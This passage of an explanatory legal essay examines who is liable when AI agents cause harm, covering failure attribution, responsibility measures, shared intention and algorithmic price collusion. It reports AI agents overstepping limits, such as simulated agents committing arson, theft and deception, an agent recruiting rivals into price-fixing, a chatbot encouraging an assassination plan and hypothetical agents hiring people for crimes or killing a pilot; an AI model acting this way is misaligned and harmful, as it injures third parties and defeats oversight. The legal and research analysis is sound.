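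The agents could vote on laws, publish articles and pay one another. They had to spend credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the designers included commands for all three because they wanted to create moral dilemmas. The arson command's description called it an extreme criminal act, to use only if the character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A language model might reasonably interpret that as an invitation to role-play.

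*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's account of its own simulations, reports 683 simulated crimes in the Gemini town, where all ten agents survived. The mixed town had 352 crimes. The Grok town had 183, but all its agents were dead within about four days. The GPT-5-mini town had only two, but its agents failed to look after themselves and died within a week. The Claude town had none. These figures come from one representative run of each town. The company ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, though the exact numbers varied.

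Two agents called Flora and Mira set 53 of the 55 fires in the mixed town, with 28 attributed to Flora and 25 to Mira in Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent. The two were also responsible for 216 of the town's 237 crimes. Both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, but their fires are not among the 683 crimes because they lived in the mixed town. These separate totals do not establish that they planned the fires together, let alone that they had an intention in the legal sense.

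Some agents behaved differently in the mixed town than among agents running on the same model. Kade, which ran on Claude, committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, and Kade responded by threatening Flora once and stealing credits from it twice. Among the Grok agents, violations fell from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. This is weak evidence about Grok, because the mixed town had only three Grok agents and there was only one run. It is better evidence that a firm cannot fully predict how its agent will behave among different agents by testing it alone or with copies of itself.

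An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation*, classes the experiment as an "AI Incident" on the ground that it harmed virtual communities and property. Anyone using such databases to count real harm by AI agents should therefore check what each entry describes.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents might also hide coordination in exchanges that look innocent, so that even someone who can read every message may be unable to detect it. They say that multi-agent systems make this and similar dangers possible, but that these dangers have not yet been widely observed in practice.

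### Naming the agent and the step

Engineers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step that made a task fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this automatically. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents had been trying to answer practical questions, which often required searching the web or reading files. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure.

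The experts looked for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes met this description, they chose the earliest. This is very close to the but-for test, with two differences. First, Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps would adjust correctly once the mistake was corrected, whereas a court would ask what the other agents would probably have done. Second, choosing the earliest mistake is only a convention, and courts often find that two people's mistakes both caused a loss.

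Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model as the investigator. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half contained the mistake. At best, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. On a more complex, hand-designed system, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

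By June 2026, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, had raised the figure for the step to 46.0% on the algorithm-generated systems and 29.1% on the hand-designed one. In October, Deng and colleagues reported 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step across the whole dataset. That month, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also reported beating the previous best results for the step by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the two parts of the dataset.

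Better models explain only some of this progress. When Deng and colleagues gave the whole log at once to the model they used for their best result, it identified the right agent in 62.5% of cases but the right step in only 17.9%. Their method first traces which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks suspicious events, follows their effects through the log, and has the model choose between the candidates. In the film example, both the method and the human experts picked step 16, where the agent misread the table.

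Accuracy can be much higher when researchers plant the errors themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 failures with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures. The planted errors were easier to find by chance, because their logs had about six candidate steps each, against about 27 in the natural ones. Duan and colleagues also trained their method separately on each dataset and had many more planted failures to train it on, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that planted errors are more obvious.

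The experts' labels are uncertain. The three annotators spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers. They discussed these answers until they agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that some failures have several valid explanations, which can point to different steps and agents. A method whose answer differs from the label may therefore have found another valid explanation.

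A method that names the right agent 72% of the time does not necessarily meet the civil standard of more than 50% in a particular case. The 72% is an average over failed question-answering tasks for which researchers had the whole log, and it may be a poor guide to how well the method would work on three firms' records of one night on one street. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an investigator can name the right agent but choose the wrong step. Naming the agent might identify the firm behind it, but it is hard to show that the firm was careless without knowing what its agent did wrong.

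### What better records would add

A useful log would contain the instructions each agent received, the messages it sent, the tools it used and their results, the version of the model that controlled it, and the time of each event. Records of what agents passed to one another are especially valuable. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses them to decide which steps a model should examine. In five sets of tests, this method found the exact step more often than the competing methods did, and with less computation.

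An agent identity would connect each message to a particular agent, and that agent to the firm that runs it. Without one, the stranger's lawyers might discover that "scheduler-7" chose one o'clock but not know whom to sue. The identity has to specify the agent's copy and version as well as its name, because a firm can run hundreds of copies of an agent and change the model behind them overnight. A digital signature on each message would also make it harder for a firm to alter the message afterwards or deny that its agent sent it.

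Records are harder to assemble when the agents belong to different firms. Researchers who test failure attribution usually have one complete log. After the power cut, X, Y and Z would each have only part of the record, in different formats. Their clocks might also disagree, which would make it harder for an investigator to tell which mistake came first. Unless the law requires them to keep their logs, they may also have deleted the part that would help the stranger.

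Even a complete log needs careful reading. Emergence AI recorded every action in its towns, but its website lists 352 crimes for the mixed town and its paper lists 237. Within the paper, the breakdown by agent attributes 28 fires to Flora, while an appendix mentions 56. Different definitions of a crime may explain some of these discrepancies, but an outsider would have to check the raw data to establish how many fires Flora set.

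Akkil and colleagues also used a language model to search the logs for deception. It flagged 28 actions in the mixed town. The researchers checked these against records of payments, votes and other events, and confirmed 12, rejected seven and could not settle nine. Across the towns, the model wrongly classed some true complaints about thefts and fires that had happened in the simulation as fabricated, so an automatic investigator can accuse an agent that truthfully reports harm.

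An investigator might apply the but-for test by correcting one step and running the agents again. However, their behaviour can vary between runs, and Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt. If the power still failed in 30 of 100 reruns with a sensible timetable, this would be some evidence that the timetable mattered, but it would not prove what would have happened that night. Rerunning the agents is also expensive, and it may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. Liao and colleagues avoid these problems by asking a language model to judge whether the correction would have worked. This is cheaper, but it doesn't test whether the model's judgement is right.

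Their method also relies on rules about responsibility that they wrote in advance. For example, the rules distinguish the agent that made a bad plan from the agent that carried it out. Such rules are probably unavoidable, but they mean that part of the answer comes from the method's designers and not from the log.

### When no single agent is at fault

Some failures have no decisive error. The decisive-error approach assumes that somebody made a mistake, so it does not fit a case like the vans, where the harm may have come only from the combination of actions.

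Other failures involve several mistakes, and correcting just one would not have been enough. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. *DCFA* (2026) instead chooses the single error whose correction would have reduced the failure most. This helps an engineer decide what to fix first, but it could mislead a court, because the second-largest error may have done almost as much damage as the largest.

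Suppose two delivery firms share the street. Agent A controls all the chargers and sets them to full power. Agents B and C each schedule one firm's vans for one o'clock. At full power, either firm's vans alone would overload the supply, but at low power both fleets together would not. All three agents act, and the medicines spoil.

Without A's act, the chargers would have stayed on low power and the medicines would have survived, so A passes the but-for test. Without B's act, C's vans would still have overloaded the supply, so B fails the test, and C fails it for the same reason. This result is odd, because the harm required at least one of the fleets to be charging.

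Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a less rigid measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on a particular act. If this number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). The outcome already depends on A, so k is 0 and A's responsibility is 1. It would depend on B if C had not acted, which is one change, so B's responsibility is 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for C.

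The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives different numbers. The calculation here covers every possible order in which the agents could act one at a time. In each order, the agent whose act completes the conditions for harm gets all the blame.

| Order | When the conditions for harm are complete | Agent that completes them |
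|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | After the second act | B |
| A, C, B | After the second act | C |
| B, A, C | After the second act | A |
| C, A, B | After the second act | A |
| B, C, A | After the third act | A |
| C, B, A | After the third act | A |

A completes the conditions in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C each complete them in one order, so each has a value of 1/6. These orders are a mathematical device and need not match the order in which the agents acted.

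The Shapley values add up to 1, so they could serve as shares of a loss. Chockler and Halpern's figures add up to 2 and instead measure how close each act came to making the difference on its own. Neither set is uniquely correct, but B and C count as contributors under both, which they do not under the but-for test.

Both measures depend on who else was involved. If ten fleets instead of two had charged at one o'clock, and any one of them would have been enough, A's Shapley value would rise from 2/3 to 10/11, and each scheduling agent's would fall to 1/110. Chockler and Halpern's figure for each scheduling agent would be 1/10. Yet A, B and C would have done exactly the same things as before.

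The figures also change if the investigator counts firms instead of agents. Suppose one firm runs both B and C. The two agents' separate Shapley values add up to 1/3, but the firm has a value of 1/2 if it is counted as one party. It then also passes the but-for test, because no vans would have been charging without its two agents. A firm could therefore make its share look smaller by dividing its work between more agents, unless the court counted the firm as one party.

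These figures depend only on which combinations of acts produce the harm, so they do not measure fault. Suppose the electricity company had assured A's operator that full power was safe, while the operators of B and C had ignored a warning not to charge at one o'clock. A would still have the highest score on both measures, although its operator had been careful and the others had not. All the figures would be the same if A's operator had ignored the warning and the others had been careful.

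Chockler and Halpern recognised part of this problem and defined blame separately from responsibility, basing it on what someone believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have none. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each should have thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his shot would kill. This is closer to the ordinary idea of fault, but it still leaves out whether the marksmen had any right to shoot, so the numbers would be the same for a lawful execution and a murder.

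## Can AI agents share an intention?

Scores like Chockler and Halpern's measure who made a difference and who should have expected to make one. They leave out purpose, which matters most in the law of joint enterprise. Ben is guilty of murder because he meant to help cause the man really serious injury. An obvious objection to comparing the brawl with a group of AI agents is that software cannot intend anything, alone or with others.

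But "intention" can refer to three things, and the objection is stronger against some than others. It can be a state of mind, such as the one a jury has to find in Ben. It can be a goal that shows in behaviour. A chess program, for example, searches for another route to checkmate when its opponent blocks the first, even if it has no desires. Or it can be an agreement to do something together.

An agreement is more than a shared goal. In 1990 the philosopher John Searle gave the example of people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. A ballet company could make the same movements as part of an outdoor performance. Everyone in the crowd intends to reach the shelter, but only the dancers intend to do something together. According to another philosopher, Michael Bratman, each dancer intends that they perform together, fits her part to the others' parts, and knows that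 the others are doing the same. The Privy Council made a similar distinction in *Mahbub Shah*, the Indian case about two men who came to a relative's aid with guns.

Flora and Mira, the two agents that set 53 of the 55 fires in Emergence AI's mixed town, are a useful test of whether AI agents can share an intention. Nobody can be guilty of burning down a virtual library, so suppose the company had connected the arson command to heaters in real warehouses and the two agents had burned down 53 of them.

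### No guilty mind in software

On the orthodox view, Flora and Mira would not be guilty of any crime. Marta Bo's chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, starts from the position that AI systems can supply neither the mental element of a crime nor the act. American computer crime law, for example, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and on this view a program can access a computer but cannot intend to do so.

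The same problem arises with encouragement. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts that the chatbot replied "I'm impressed" and "That's very wise". Chail got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow before police arrested him. A friend who sent those messages could have been an accessory, because even slight encouragement can meet the conduct element. In *Giannetto*, the court accepted that saying "oh goody" to a man who says he is going to commit murder would be enough. The chatbot's words were at least as encouraging, but the mental element was missing.

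Some scholars would loosen this requirement. Thomas Weigend, in another chapter of Gless and Whalen-Bridge, reports Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch's suggestion that the law could treat some AI systems as reasoning well enough to show insufficient regard for other people's interests. Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder go further and reject free will as the basis of guilt. They think robots could become offenders if society came to expect them to obey its norms, as it expects companies to. Weigend replies that present robots cannot make free decisions or feel that they are being punished. His point about free decisions assumes that guilt requires free will, which Simmler and Markwalder deny. His point about punishment is harder to answer, since it is unclear what convicting Flora would achieve.

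Civil courts have also had to decide whose knowledge counts when software acts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell Ether at about 250 times the market price, with no human involved in the trades. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 had known of the mistake. Most of the judges in Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer who wrote B2C2's software had known, and found no such knowledge. This approach suited a program that followed fixed rules, but it would work less well for an agent that runs on a language model, because its actions don't follow from rules that a programmer wrote.

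On the orthodox view, people at Emergence AI could still be prosecuted. In England, a person who knows of a risk of damage by fire and unreasonably takes it can be guilty of arson without intending the damage. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then done nothing about it. Staff who learned of the first warehouse fires and left the heaters connected would be in much the same position. A prosecutor would not need to show that Flora and Mira had any intention, shared or individual.

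### What an agent's goal reveals about people

The goals an AI system shows in its behaviour can still be useful as evidence. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use three features of the system as proxies for the fault of the people behind it. Its goal-directedness would stand in for intention, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety design for the care its makers took.

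Their main example is a fictional system called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. A court would first look at what the developer trained CreatorBot to do. Training it to get around copyright protection would be evidence of intention, while training it to gather data as fast as possible, with legal checks as a lower priority, would suggest recklessness. The court would then look at the logs. If CreatorBot had recorded a high probability of infringement and gone ahead, the developer would find it hard to argue that the infringement was unforeseeable.

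Mukherjee and Chang apply a formula from the American judge Learned Hand to the safety design. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If a lock on the arson command cost £5,000 and prevented a 10% chance of a £1 million fire, B would be £5,000 and PL would be £100,000, so leaving out the lock would be careless.

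The results go into a graph in which arrows connect people, companies and AI agents. Each arrow is weighted, for example as "heavy" or "light", by its importance to liability. A user who innocently asked for a report would get a light arrow, while one who told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions would get a heavy one. These weights are judgements, so two experts could draw the same arrows but weight them differently and disagree about who should pay.

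The proxy for intention is the weakest of the three. Mukherjee and Chang describe an AI system's goal as the encoded will of its creators, but a language model can pursue aims that nobody chose. Emergence AI gave its agents an arson command but also prohibited arson, so Flora's fires reveal little about what the company wanted. The other two proxies are more informative, because after a few fires the company would have known what the agents were likely to do and could have removed the command. Mukherjee and Chang accept that some new behaviour may not be traceable to any design choice. Under their framework, there is no fault if a reasonable developer could not have predicted the harm and no design flaw made it possible.

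Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate the question of whether an AI system is a legal person from whether a court should treat its conduct as intentional. They would answer the second question for one legal rule at a time, using a list of factors. This division is sensible because a court could, for instance, decide that 53 fires were not "accidental" under an insurance policy without finding Flora guilty of anything.

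Courts already infer a company's purpose from how it designs its services. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that in the United States, helping with a crime generally makes someone guilty only if he wanted the crime to succeed, and that knowing about it is not enough. It compares the prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx. Backpage's staff edited prostitution advertisements to hide what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. X, Y and Z are much closer to FedEx, and unlike FedEx they had received no warnings.

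### Judging conduct instead of intention

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that because AI programs lack intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards, such as how a reasonable person would have behaved or what consequences were foreseeable. If liability depended on intention, a firm could escape it by giving a job to software instead of an employee. Since the programs are not responsible actors, Ayres and Balkin regard the people who design, deploy and use them as the real parties in interest. Holding Flora to a standard of reasonable care therefore means asking whether Emergence AI took reasonable steps to prevent fires.

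The law has long dealt with dangerous agents whose intentions do not matter. In *People v. Knoller*, a woman in San Francisco kept walking two very large dogs without muzzles, although they had threatened or attacked people and other animals about thirty times. The dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of her building. The California Supreme Court held that Knoller could be guilty of murder if she knew she was endangering someone's life, and a judge later reinstated her murder conviction. Her liability did not depend on what the dogs intended or whether they shared an intention.

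But Knoller's own state of mind did matter, which weakens the argument for objective standards in criminal law. One way to apply such a standard is to presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. Parliament rejected that presumption for English criminal trials in 1967 by providing that a jury need not infer intention merely because a result was natural and probable. Recklessness is a compromise because, as *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains, the defendant must have been aware of the risk, but an outside standard determines whether taking it was acceptable. The argument is much stronger in civil law, because negligence already works in the way Ayres and Balkin recommend.

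*Acting with AI* (2026) offers a more specific standard, based on ideas about joint planning like Bratman's. A developer would meet it if the agent's design enforced the norms that people follow when they plan together, for example by making the agent verify its user's constraints before it acts. The proposal is partly based on a case in which a personal agent allegedly committed its user to a large sponsorship payment. A judge can check whether a system has such a safeguard without expertise in machine learning. However, the standard concerns cooperation between an agent and its user. In the van example, X's agent could have verified all its user's constraints and still helped to overload the street, because the user had set no limit on power.

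### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

In 2010 Gabriel Hallevy set out three ways to apply criminal law to AI systems. One treats the system as an innocent agent, someone who carries out a criminal act without guilt, and treats the person who used it as the principal. Another would convict the system itself, counting its data processing as knowledge and its programmed aim as intention. A third applies the natural and probable consequences rule to crimes that nobody asked the system to commit.

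Hallevy's example of that last model is an autopilot with instructions to protect a flight's mission. When the human pilot decides to turn back, the autopilot treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. If a reasonable programmer would have foreseen this, Hallevy would convict the programmer of a crime of negligence, where the law has a suitable one. If the programmer had meant the system to commit some other crime, such as a robbery, Hallevy would convict him of the killing as if he had intended it.

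The first half of this proposal is ordinary negligence. The second half punishes someone for an intentional crime because of what he failed to foresee, which is the flaw that led California to abolish the rule for murder. In the warehouse example, nobody at Emergence AI had planned a crime, so its staff could be guilty of a negligence offence at most. But a thief who had taken over Flora to steal from the warehouses could be guilty of arson under Hallevy's rule, even if he never imagined that Flora would start a fire.

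### Krook's criminal mastermind

Krook considers AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people. An agent with a credit card can already pay human "taskers" through online platforms. In one of Krook's examples, an agent plans a terrorist attack and pays different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find the location of a sporting event and get tickets to it. Each job is legal and looks harmless. A tasker who knows only about the backpack is an innocent agent.

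Krook works through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI agent, its developer or the tasker would be criminally liable.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to crime by itself | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user asks for a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
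| Several users instruct an agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A user's agents recruit more agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts liability as clear in one of the 20 combinations, conditional in ten and absent in nine. Krook presumably treated the two "unlikely" entries as conditional and the "very unlikely" one as absent, since doing so produces these totals.

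The count overstates the gap. Five of the nine combinations without liability concern the AI agent itself, which nobody can convict in any scenario. Among the 15 combinations that involve people or firms, liability is clear in one, conditional in ten and absent in four. In one of those four, the user escapes liability because the police cannot identify him, not because the law permits what he did. Some combinations are also more common than others, so nine out of 20 is not the chance that a crime would go unpunished.

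The multi-agent scenario is still a problem. Krook compares it to a terrorist organisation with separate cells, whose low-level members don't know the whole plan. If a Claude agent, a ChatGPT agent and a DeepSeek agent each contributed a step to a crime, it would be hard to show that any of their developers foresaw it. A user who had planned the crime would be guilty, but one who had only told the first agent "make me lots of money" probably would not be.

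Krook's analysis of the second scenario contains a legal error. Elsewhere Krook correctly explains that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime. But when the agent commits a more serious crime than the user wanted, Krook asks whether the user foresaw that crime as possible. That is the *Chan Wing-Siu* test, which *Jogee* abolished in 2016.

Suppose a user tells an agent to arrange a burglary, and the agent hires a man who knows what the job is. The user realises that the burglar might attack anyone he finds at home. The burglar finds a woman there and deliberately injures her very seriously. On Krook's test, foresight would make the user an accessory to that attack. Under *Jogee*, the jury would have to be sure that the user meant to help or encourage the burglar to cause such an injury if the need arose, and foresight would only be evidence of that intent. The "yes" in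 the table is therefore correct for the burglary, but for the attack it should be "depends on intent". If the victim died, the user could still be guilty of manslaughter.

The rules about accessories, including *Jogee*, do not apply if the agent commits the further crime without a guilty human, because there is no principal for the user to assist. Suppose the user asks the agent to steal passwords from a hospital, and it also wipes the hospital's files. The court would have to decide whether the user committed the further crime himself, with the agent as his tool. Recklessness about damage to data can be enough for guilt under English computer misuse law, so what the user foresaw could matter more than in a case with a human accomplice.

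To close the gaps, Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no fault, for users and taskers who take commonly known risks and for developers whose systems cause large-scale harm. Krook would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. This would at least punish a deliberate act, though it would need an exception for safety researchers. Strict criminal liability for ordinary users is harder to justify because, unlike Dan, who threw punches, someone who asks for money-making ideas has not joined in anything dangerous.

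### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competition law is the best guide to the third meaning of intention, because courts applying it have spent decades distinguishing agreements from merely similar conduct. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and the government and victims can bring civil claims.

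Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can keep their prices high without an agreement. Each owner can read the other's sign and knows that the other would match a price cut within the hour, so neither gains by cutting. Customers may pay as much as they would if the owners had secretly agreed on prices. American courts call this conscious parallelism and do not treat it as an offence by itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a claimant must allege more than parallel behaviour to begin a case.

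Using software doesn't change people's liability when they have agreed first. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on the prices and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

The harder case is software that learns to keep prices high by itself. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published an experiment with simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program chose a price, received data on the resulting profit and stored the last round's prices. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not send messages. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and then both gradually raised their prices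 again. The programs learned this pattern, which resembles punishment followed by forgiveness, by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds in a very stable market.

Language models need far less practice. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices, and the agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Agents reminded that lower prices usually bring more sales charged less than agents warned not to undermine profitability, although neither instruction mentioned cooperating with a rival. A manager could easily write the warning without thinking of a cartel.

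These agents still had no contact except through prices. In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had used messages to recruit its competitors into a price-fixing arrangement. Such messages between human managers would be strong evidence of an illegal agreement. The case of Flora and Mira also lacks a message in which one proposed dividing the fires and the other accepted. Even that would not make them conspirators in England, where criminal conspiracy requires one person to agree with another. For the same reason, a human who plots a crime only with an AI agent is not guilty of conspiracy there.

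### Why parallel behaviour is usually lawful

The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. A petrol station that considers its rival's likely response is behaving as any sensible business would. A court that found this illegal would have to order the owner to ignore the rival's price, and it is hard to see how anyone could obey. A few years later, Richard Posner disagreed, arguing that a high price can work as an offer and a matching price as an acceptance, so the law could treat the result as an agreement. But as a judge, he applied the orthodox rule in a 2015 case about text message prices.

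Turner's argument is weaker for software. The economist Joseph Harrington pointed out in 2018 that courts look for communication between people partly because they cannot inspect a manager's strategy. With a program, they can read the strategy or test how it responds to a rival's price cut. Harrington therefore suggested prohibiting certain kinds of pricing program outright. A court could order a firm to remove a retaliation rule from its software much more easily than order a shopkeeper to ignore competitors. An agent based on a language model may have no such rule to remove, but its operator could still test how it responds and change its instructions.

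### RealPage and the new statutes

The most important American dispute about pricing software involves landlords who chose to use the same software, sold by RealPage, to recommend rents. In August 2024 the Department of Justice alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, and that the software used this data to recommend higher rents to all of them. Landlords allegedly had to justify rejecting a recommendation, and RealPage's "pricing advisors" dealt with disagreements. Lawyers call this structure a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with RealPage as the hub and the landlords as the spokes.

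*Operational Agency* reports that in 2023 a federal court allowed renters' claims about ordinary flats to go ahead but dismissed the claims about student housing. In November 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to settlements worth $141.8 million with 27 landlords, who also promised to stop sharing confidential data with RealPage. The same month, the Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. Under its terms, the software could no longer use competitors' confidential data to set current rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. None of these settlements establishes whether the landlords had formed an illegal agreement.

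*Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a case about hotels in Las Vegas, shows how much the confidential data matters. Guests complained that competing hotels used the same pricing software. A federal appeals court rejected the claim on appeal, which concerned the hotels' licences for the software. The guests did not allege on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another, the software did not share one hotel's confidential data with the others, and the hotels could ignore its recommendations. Buying the same tool as a competitor is not in itself a conspiracy, just as two attackers do not join forces by buying knives from the same shop.

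State legislatures have begun to change the rules. A California law in force since January 2026 bans both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and pressuring others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because claimants no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York went further for rented homes. A law passed there in 2025 bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" for several landlords. This comes close to removing the need to prove an agreement, but it still requires a mental element in the landlord.

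Neither law prohibits separate agents from adapting to one another's public prices. Contact between the agents could make their conduct unlawful, at least in Europe, where competition law also covers "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a shared booking system sent travel agencies a message about a limit on online discounts. The EU's highest court held that a national court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. The national court could not presume that an agency knew of the message merely because the administrator had sent it. This distinction would be harder to apply to a firm whose AI agent receives a similar proposal and acts on it before any employee has seen it.

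Similar behaviour is also weaker evidence of contact among AI agents than among people. If ten landlords raised their rents by exactly 7.3% on the same day, an investigator would suspect a meeting. Ten copies of one model might do the same without communicating, because they received the same information. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents in Emergence AI's Claude town voted on 58 proposals with a 98% approval rate. They may have persuaded one another or agreed because they shared a model. To tell which, an investigator would need to compare their messages with what each copy does alone.

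The agents in the van example not only adapted to one another but also communicated and, in a behavioural sense, agreed on a plan. But the plan was to charge forty vans, which is lawful, and it did not include the overload. Even a court that accepted that AI agents can share an intention would not find a shared intention to do harm in this case.

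## Who can be charged or sued if an AI agent is not a legal person?

Even if an English court accepted that Flora and Mira shared an intention to burn down warehouses, it could not try them, because neither is a legal person. Several legal rules make one person answer for a wrong that another person committed, but those rules do not apply when the only "wrongdoer" is software. The people and firms behind the agents can then be liable only for what they did themselves.

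### Helping an agent that cannot commit a crime

Carl is guilty of murder as an accessory because Adam committed murder. If a security robot had killed the man instead, Carl would not have been an accessory, even if he had shouted the same words with the same intention, because a robot cannot commit murder.

A bus conductor escaped liability in this way in *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940). He signalled to his driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The driver could not see behind the bus and had relied on the signal, so the magistrates cleared him of careless driving. They convicted the conductor of aiding and abetting, but the High Court quashed that conviction because the driver had not driven carelessly and there was therefore no offence to aid. The conductor could hardly be guilty as the principal either, since he was not driving. A person who carelessly gave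 the same signal to a self-driving bus would be in a similar position.

English courts sometimes convict a helper when the person who did the act is innocent. In *Millward* (1994), an employer sent a worker out with a badly maintained trailer, which came loose on the road and killed someone. The jury acquitted the worker of causing death by reckless driving, but the Court of Appeal upheld the employer's conviction for procuring the offence. That reasoning still requires a person to perform the prohibited act, and on the orthodox view an AI system can neither perform such an act nor have a guilty mind.

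*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) explains that international criminal law has the same gap. If a fully autonomous system does what would normally amount to a war crime, nobody can be guilty of aiding it, because legally there was no crime. Military commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also covers people who contribute to a crime by a "group of persons" with a common purpose, but a group of AI agents would not fit those words.

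This difficulty does not arise when humans commit the crime and AI only assists them. Coco imagines an intelligence officer who oversees the development of an AI system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. A government then uses the system to round those people up. The officer could be guilty of aiding that persecution. Under the ICC's statute, a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while other international tribunals have accepted knowledge as enough.

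### Plotting with software

Conspiracy in England requires an agreement between people, so plotting only with an AI agent is not conspiracy. But two users who agree on a crime and give the work to their agents are conspirators, even if the agents never carry it out. The agreement can be conditional. In *Jackson* (1985), which Krook discusses, the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, so that he would get a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiring to pervert the course of justice.

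Making AI agents legal persons might not be enough to change this. In *McDonnell* (1966), prosecutors accused a man of conspiring with two companies that he alone ran. The companies were legal persons, but the judge rejected the charge because only one human mind was involved. A law that gave AI agents personhood would therefore also have to specify whether an agent has a "mind" separate from that of the person or firm it acts for.

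Some American states are more flexible. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced many state criminal codes, allows a court to convict someone who agrees to commit a crime with an undercover police officer, even though the officer is only pretending to agree. But the officer is a person, so this rule does not obviously cover an agreement with software.

### An employee's mistake and an agent's mistake

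The gap in civil law is easiest to see by comparing an AI agent with an employee. Suppose firm Y had a human scheduler who negligently overlooked a warning about the street's power supply and started all forty vans at one o'clock. Y would have to pay for the spoiled medicines, however carefully it had chosen and trained him, under vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another person's wrong even if the first party was not at fault.

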